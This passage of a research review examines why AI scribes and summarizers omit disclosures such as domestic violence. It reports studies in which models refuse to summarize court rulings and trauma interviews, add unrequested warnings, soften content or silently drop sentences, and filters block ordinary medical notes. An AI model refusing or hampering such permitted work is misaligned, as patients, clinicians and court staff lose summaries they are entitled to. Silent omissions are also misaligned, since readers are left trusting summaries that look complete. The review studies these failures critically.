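This research gives no clear reason to expect a model to leave out the violence because it is mentioned last. A model that favors the beginning of a text would be slightly more likely to omit it, but one that favors both ends would be more likely to keep it. Position may also matter less here because the consultation is far shorter than the records Basu used. In any case, a transcript rarely ends with the disclosure. If the doctor then spends five minutes asking about the violence, it is no longer a passing remark, and the model should be more likely to include it. If the doctor spends that time arranging an X-ray instead, the remark is no longer at the very end.

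If a summary omits the violence, the more plausible reasons are that the violence takes up one sentence and has no obvious connection with the knee.

Patients may also disclose violence indirectly. The woman might say only, "I'd rather not be at home this weekend, the way he's been." A model has to infer that she may be in danger, but scribes often have instructions not to infer anything. For example, the prompts in *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) instruct the model not to "make up or infer any information" beyond the transcript. This rule sensibly guards against invented facts, but a model that follows it might write "prefers not to be at home this weekend" or leave the remark out.

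If indirectness explains the omission, models should also leave out neutral hints. If the patient said, "I'd rather not drive this weekend, the way I've been," a cautious model might fail to report that she may have been fainting. Comparing this remark with the one that hints at violence would test whether indirectness is a sufficient explanation. If a model recognized the possible fainting but not the possible violence, the omission would need another explanation.

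### Notes with no place for the fact

A template can cause the same omission even if the model treats every subject alike. *AegisVox* (2026), a study of privacy in medical recordings, includes a prompt that tells GPT-5.4 to fill in seven sections:

- the main complaint
- how the current problem developed
- drugs the patient takes
- any allergies
- "pertinent history", along with symptoms elsewhere in the body
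- the doctor's assessment
- next steps

The list has no section for social history, where clinicians usually record drinking and home life. In the knee consultation, the pain and the naproxen have obvious places. The drinking and the violence could go under "pertinent history", but only if the model treats them as pertinent to a painful knee. The prompt's request for a concise note may also lead the model to leave them out.

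Some scribes write each section separately, which can make the problem worse. The custom-built scribe has a prompt for each section and instructs the model to provide only what that prompt requests. If no prompt covers home life, the model can follow every instruction and still leave the violence out of the note. This scribe also removes statements that a topic "was not discussed". This keeps notes short, but a doctor reading one later can't tell whether nobody mentioned abuse or the scribe left it out.

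Other templates have a clear place for social facts. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, psychiatrists in Dubai used one based on the bio-psycho-social model, which considers a patient's psychological state and social circumstances along with biology. Violence at home would fit naturally into such a note.

A model using a template without a social history section would also omit neutral facts, such as that the patient lives with her sister. But the model could still seem biased against sensitive content, because so many sensitive facts are social. Suppose a template causes a model to omit half of all social facts and 5% of medical ones, whether or not they are sensitive. If 60% of the sensitive facts in a set of consultations are social, compared with 10% of the neutral ones, the model will omit 32% of the sensitive facts and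 9.5% of the neutral ones.

Comparing notes written with and without a social history heading could separate the template's effect from the model's. If adding the heading restored disclosures of violence and neutral facts about home life equally well, the template would be the likely cause of the omissions. If it restored only the neutral facts, the model would be treating the two kinds of information differently.

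The test should include consultations in which nobody discusses home life, because a heading can also lead a model to invent content for it. A note that reads "feels safe at home" when the doctor never asked could be more dangerous than one that omits the subject. The prompt in *AegisVox* reduces this risk by allowing empty sections and requiring an exact quotation from the transcript for every item.

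## Explanations from safety training, refusals and content filters

A model might also leave the violence out of the knee consultation because its developer trained it to be careful with such subjects. Subbiah and colleagues suggested this when summaries of life stories glossed over abuse and bereavement. Safety training and related measures could cause omissions in three ways:

- Raters may reward caution. If the people or models that score summaries during post-training slightly prefer "some stress at home" to "partner has hit her twice", training makes the vaguer version more likely.
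- Refusals may spread. A model that learns to decline requests for help with hurting someone may also become wary of texts in which someone describes being hurt.
- A separate filter may block the transcript or the finished note, whatever the model would have written.

If raters favor caution, training on their ratings could directly teach a model to omit or soften sensitive content. Content filters and refusals that spread to harmless requests would mainly leave the doctor with no summary, although a model prone to refusing might instead drop the troubling sentence and summarize the rest.

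### What safety training should change

If safety training is the cause, the gap in omission rates between sensitive facts and matched neutral ones should be larger after post-training than before. It should also grow more for subjects that safety policies list, such as self-harm, sexual abuse and drugs, than for subjects that people are ashamed of but policies ignore, such as debt and incontinence. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

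| Sensitive subjects | Gap before post-training | Gap after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in safety policies | 2 points | 10 points |
| Stigmatized but not listed | 2 points | 3 points |

The gap grows by 8 points for the listed subjects and by 1 point for the others. Anything in post-training, including learning to write shorter notes, could explain the 1 point they have in common. The remaining 7 points would be good evidence that safety training matters, because the explanations in the previous section, training data and salience, don't predict that growth.

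Nobody seems to have run this test on summaries. The nearest substitutes use survey questions and fiction.

### Survey questions at each stage of training

In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) gave 26 models 864 questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They classified 29 questions as sensitive because safety training commonly targets their subjects, such as domestic violence or the acceptance of gay and transgender people. They classified another 47 as benign, such as how important family is. Fully post-trained models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones.

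For OLMo 32B, an open model with a public version from each stage of training, refusals of sensitive questions rose at every stage:

| Stage of post-training | What the model learns from | Sensitive questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Examples of good responses | 9.3% |
| Direct preference optimization | Pairs of better and worse responses | 18.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Automatic checks of its answers | 35.7% |

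The gap between sensitive and benign questions also widened at each stage for both OLMo and Tulu 3, another family of open models, as the safety-training explanation predicts. However, the largest increase came in the last stage, where rewards depend on automatic checks, so cautious raters can't easily account for all of the widening.

Zahraei and colleagues also compared the survey results with the probabilities that models assigned to the possible answers when they refused. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the answers implied by these probabilities scored 0.718, while the answers that models actually gave to sensitive questions scored 0.690. The difference is small, but it suggests that the models often refused despite having a reasonable answer. A summarizer might likewise detect a disclosure and still omit it.

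The difference disappeared on average when the researchers used a broader set of 222 questions that language models had rated as sensitive. They concluded that the effect occurs in the narrow range of subjects that safety training targets, not across sensitive subjects in general. This result fits the prediction about listed and unlisted subjects only loosely, because the researchers compared the accuracy of hidden answers, not how often models refused.

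The experiment also didn't test how models report a source. A model that won't give an opinion on homosexuality may readily record that a patient is gay. The pattern isn't inevitable either, because GPT-5 refused sensitive questions hardly more often than benign ones.

### Calmer and more even stories

Post-training also makes fiction calmer. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, had OLMo 32B continue 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from a free website. They used the version from before post-training and one from each of the three later stages. They cut each story at four points, had each version write five continuations, and compared these with what the author had written.

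To measure how a story moves between themes, the researchers calculated how far the meaning shifts from each sentence to the next, then divided the standard deviation of these shifts by their mean. A story that stays on one subject and then abruptly changes to another scores high, and one that moves in even steps scores low. The *New Yorker* stories averaged 0.105. The model's stories averaged 0.096 before post-training and 0.081 at the end of it, 22% below the *New Yorker* stories. The model's shifts were about as large on average, but more even.

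This could conceivably matter for the knee consultation, where the mention of violence abruptly changes the subject. A model that favors gradual transitions might be more likely to omit such a remark from a note, though that is speculative.

To measure emotion, a classifier gave each sentence one label. The table shows the results for the *New Yorker* stories.

| Sentences labeled as | Authors | Model before post-training | Model after post-training |
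|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

Before post-training, the model's stories had far more conflict than the authors' stories, and afterward they had far less, so post-training overcorrected. Conflict and surprise were also less common in the post-trained versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma than in the base versions. But sadness and loss stayed fairly stable in OLMo's stories after the first stage of post-training, which counts against the idea that post-training removes all distressing content.

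How models continue stories is an imperfect guide to how they summarize, mainly because a continuation has no facts to preserve. A model that gives a tense story a peaceful ending hasn't left anything out. Li and colleagues also consider reduced variation desirable in summaries, where readers want consistency.

The cause is also unclear. The version before post-training received only the opening of the story, while the later ones also received an instruction to continue it, which may explain part of the first change. Li and colleagues mention several other possibilities, including raters' preference for conventional stories and the large amount of practical prose in the training examples, neither of which is a safety measure. The study is good evidence that post-training can tone down conflict in stories, but it only weakly supports safety training as the reason.

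### Omission without refusal

Models can leave out widely reported accusations without refusing to discuss a person. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) analyzed 156,486 answers from 14 models to requests for information about 2,371 political figures. Only 3.3% of the answers were refusals.

The researchers had a language model check the other valid answers for good and bad conduct, such as promoting education or committing war crimes. They counted an omission when a model's answer left out something that at least 80% of the models attributed to the person. In English, GPT-4o omitted at least one such crime for 9% of 310 people born in developed countries other than the United States.

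The next table covers answers in Spanish about people from the same group of countries. It shows how often each model omitted at least one widely reported harm or contribution to the United Nations' development goals, which include reducing poverty and improving health.

| Model | Omitted a harm (459 people) | Omitted a contribution (793 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 1.5 | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 11.9% |
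| DeepSeek 2.5 | 8.5% | 10.1% |
| Mistral Large | 9.2% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 9.4% | 13.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 9.8% | 8.7% |
| Jamba 1.5 | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 34.9% | 41.4% |

Six of the eight models omitted contributions more often than harms. If safety training had made them reluctant to accuse people, they would more likely have omitted harms more often. This isn't conclusive, because a model has more chances to miss a contribution when a person has many widely reported ones.

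Llama 3.2's high omission rates may reflect limited ability. It has 90 billion parameters, compared with 405 billion for Llama 3.1, and may contain less information about these people. Noels and colleagues excluded the smallest models because they often failed to identify the person or gave made-up information. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen 2.5 is smaller than Llama 3.2 and omitted much less. Shorter answers don't explain the difference between the two Llama models either, because Llama 3.2's answers were longer on average than Llama 3.1's.

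Answer length may affect how much other models omit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two models from China and Russia tended to omit more than the rest, but they also wrote the shortest answers, and the researchers didn't adjust for length.

The method also can't detect omissions that most models share. If safety training led most models to avoid an accusation, fewer than 80% would mention it, and the researchers would count no omissions. A study of summaries would avoid this problem by checking each summary against its source. Its results would also be easier to interpret, because a model that has just read about the violence can't omit it for lack of knowledge.

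Noels and colleagues found that models rarely had both high refusal rates and high omission rates. Wenxiaoyan, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, seldom refused to discuss Chinese political figures but often left out information. A low refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a model's answers are complete.

### Refusals to process court rulings and interviews

Some recent models still refuse to summarize legitimate documents about serious crimes. Staff at Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court use language models to summarize and translate short passages, some of which describe sexual offenses in detail. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 100 passages from the court's public rulings. Of these, 89% were in a category for sexual content and minors, and the rest described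 physical violence.

| Model | Refused to summarize | Added a warning to the summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B (OpenAI) | 14.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 7.2% | 3.7% |
| Apertus 70B (Swiss) | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All five models received the same passages, so the differences come from how developers built and trained them. Language models don't inevitably refuse such material.

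The models should refuse much less often in the court's everyday work. Wuhrmann and colleagues chose the 100 most severe passages from a pool of 648, and refusals and warnings were rare in the rest of the pool. A remark that a partner has hit someone twice is far milder than most of the selected passages and would probably not trigger a refusal from these models.

The researchers also tried to measure whether the summaries sanitized the passages, the outcome closest to omission and softening, but dropped this measure because the LLM judges couldn't score it consistently. Qwen3's perfect record therefore means only that it always produced a summary without a warning, and it may still have left out facts.

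Refusals were far more common in an experiment with smaller and older models. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026) tested two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on interviews with 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence. The models had to list the themes in short excerpts, though in some additional runs the smaller model received whole interviews. On average, the models refused 44% of the requests. The most common stated reason was the violence in the men's accounts, but the models also often refused passages about sex or race. A racial slur almost guaranteed a refusal, even when the man wasn't using it as an insult.

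The best runs still found all 11 main themes that human researchers had identified, but those runs listed thousands of themes, so some would match by luck. The share of requests refused had little relationship with the share of themes found, probably because the men returned to the same themes throughout their interviews. However, a disclosure that someone makes only once would be lost if the model refused that excerpt.

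### Filters that block whole documents

Content filters can block ordinary medical notes. In *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*, researchers used GPT-4 through a Microsoft service to check 200 emergency department notes for whether the patients had been in jail or prison. The service's filter blocked 3 of the notes (1.5%, 95% confidence interval 0.3% to 4.3%). The study used an early version of GPT-4, and there is no comparable figure for the filters hospitals use now.

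*Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) tested whether models could identify encyclopedia articles by asking questions. Two of the six model providers, both hosted in China, refused to process parts of this ordinary text. Z.ai's filter rejected every request that contained 1,024 documents but accepted smaller ones. Moonshot's filter rejected most requests with 1,024 documents and also rejected requests with 512, but accepted smaller ones. The error messages did not identify the passage responsible.

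Long documents are more vulnerable because each passage is another chance to trigger the filter. If a filter flags a fraction p of paragraphs at random and blocks any request with a flagged paragraph, it will block a document of n paragraphs with probability:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A filter that flags 1 paragraph in 500, and blocks any document with a flagged paragraph, would block 2% of 10-paragraph notes but 86% of 1,000-paragraph records. So people with long histories of psychiatric or social care would lose their summaries more often, even if the filter were no more likely to flag a given paragraph of their records than of anyone else's.

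Filters also flag text that only mentions harm, as the audit of guardrails in the previous section found. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that an OpenAI moderation tool flagged a considerable amount of educational, historical and news text as violent. One example was a biographical passage about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. A bereaved patient's account of a similar accident might be flagged too.

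Microsoft acknowledges that the content filter in its Copilot Chat assistant can interfere with legitimate work. By default, the filter covers sexual material, violence, hate speech, fairness concerns and self-harm. By October 2025, Microsoft (2025) had launched a setting that lets organizations give selected staff control over the filter, for work such as law enforcement, legal review and social work. Microsoft tells these users that they can then summarize content that was "previously blocked", which confirms that the filter has prevented people from summarizing sensitive documents. The company's instructions don't include how often this happened.

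Microsoft's list doesn't mention drugs, alcohol or mental illness other than self-harm. If this filter were the main cause of missing information, it should affect records of self-harm and sexual abuse much more than records of heavy drinking.

### What developers intend

OpenAI's stated policy favors complete summaries of most sensitive material. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells them never to refuse a request unless the rules require it and not to censor topics in ways that could shut some viewpoints out of public life. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) again described the document as OpenAI's formal framework for model behavior.

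The rules are more specific about text a user supplies. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, models may transform restricted content, including sensitive personal data, but not sexual content involving minors. Summarizing is a kind of transformation, so these rules should not stop a model from reporting the violence or the drinking in the knee consultation.

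Disclosures of childhood sexual abuse are harder to classify. A plain statement that a patient was abused at the age of eight isn't sexual content in the ordinary sense, but a model or filter may treat it as such. The exception may also help explain why OpenAI's GPT-OSS refused so many of the Swiss passages. If so, OpenAI may have intended some of those refusals.

A policy against unnecessary refusals doesn't prevent softening. In the paraphrasing experiment described earlier, GPT-4o-mini rarely refused but toned down most of the taboo sentences. Such a policy could even encourage omissions. If training penalizes a model both for refusing and for writing anything graphic, the model can avoid both penalties by summarizing everything except the graphic part. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested for it.

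### Which is more dangerous

A refusal is usually safer than an omission because the reader can see a refusal. Suppose two AI scribes each process 1,000 consultations in which a patient discloses violence. One refuses to write 50 notes and includes the disclosure in the rest. The other writes every note but leaves the disclosure out of 50.

Doctors would have to write the 50 refused notes themselves. If they left out the violence 28% of the time, as clinicians did in Gerber and colleagues' study, 14 disclosures would be lost. With the scribe that omits, doctors would have to notice what was missing. If they caught a third of the omissions, the upper end of the range in the experiment on AI-drafted messages, about 33 disclosures would be lost. These percentages come from quite different settings, so the exact numbers mean little. But the scribe that omits would do as well as the one that refuses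 only if its omissions were much easier to catch than current evidence suggests.

Refusals take up the time of doctors and social workers, and they mostly affect the people with the most distressing histories. Wuhrmann and colleagues point out that court staff may see warnings as an attempt to influence how they judge a case.

Refusals can also go unnoticed. Software often handles a long record by dividing it into parts, summarizing each one and combining the results. If the model refuses one part and the software carries on, the final summary will look complete. Similarly, refused excerpts from the interviews about firearm violence added nothing to the list of themes. In the study of emergency notes, the researchers left the three blocked notes out of their analysis, so its results don't cover the notes most likely to trigger a filter.

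Developers can prevent this fairly easily by having the software report any part that the model or filter declined to process. A social worker who reads "pages 41 to 44 could not be summarized" knows to read those pages. The software cannot as easily flag a sentence that the model processed but left out of the summary.
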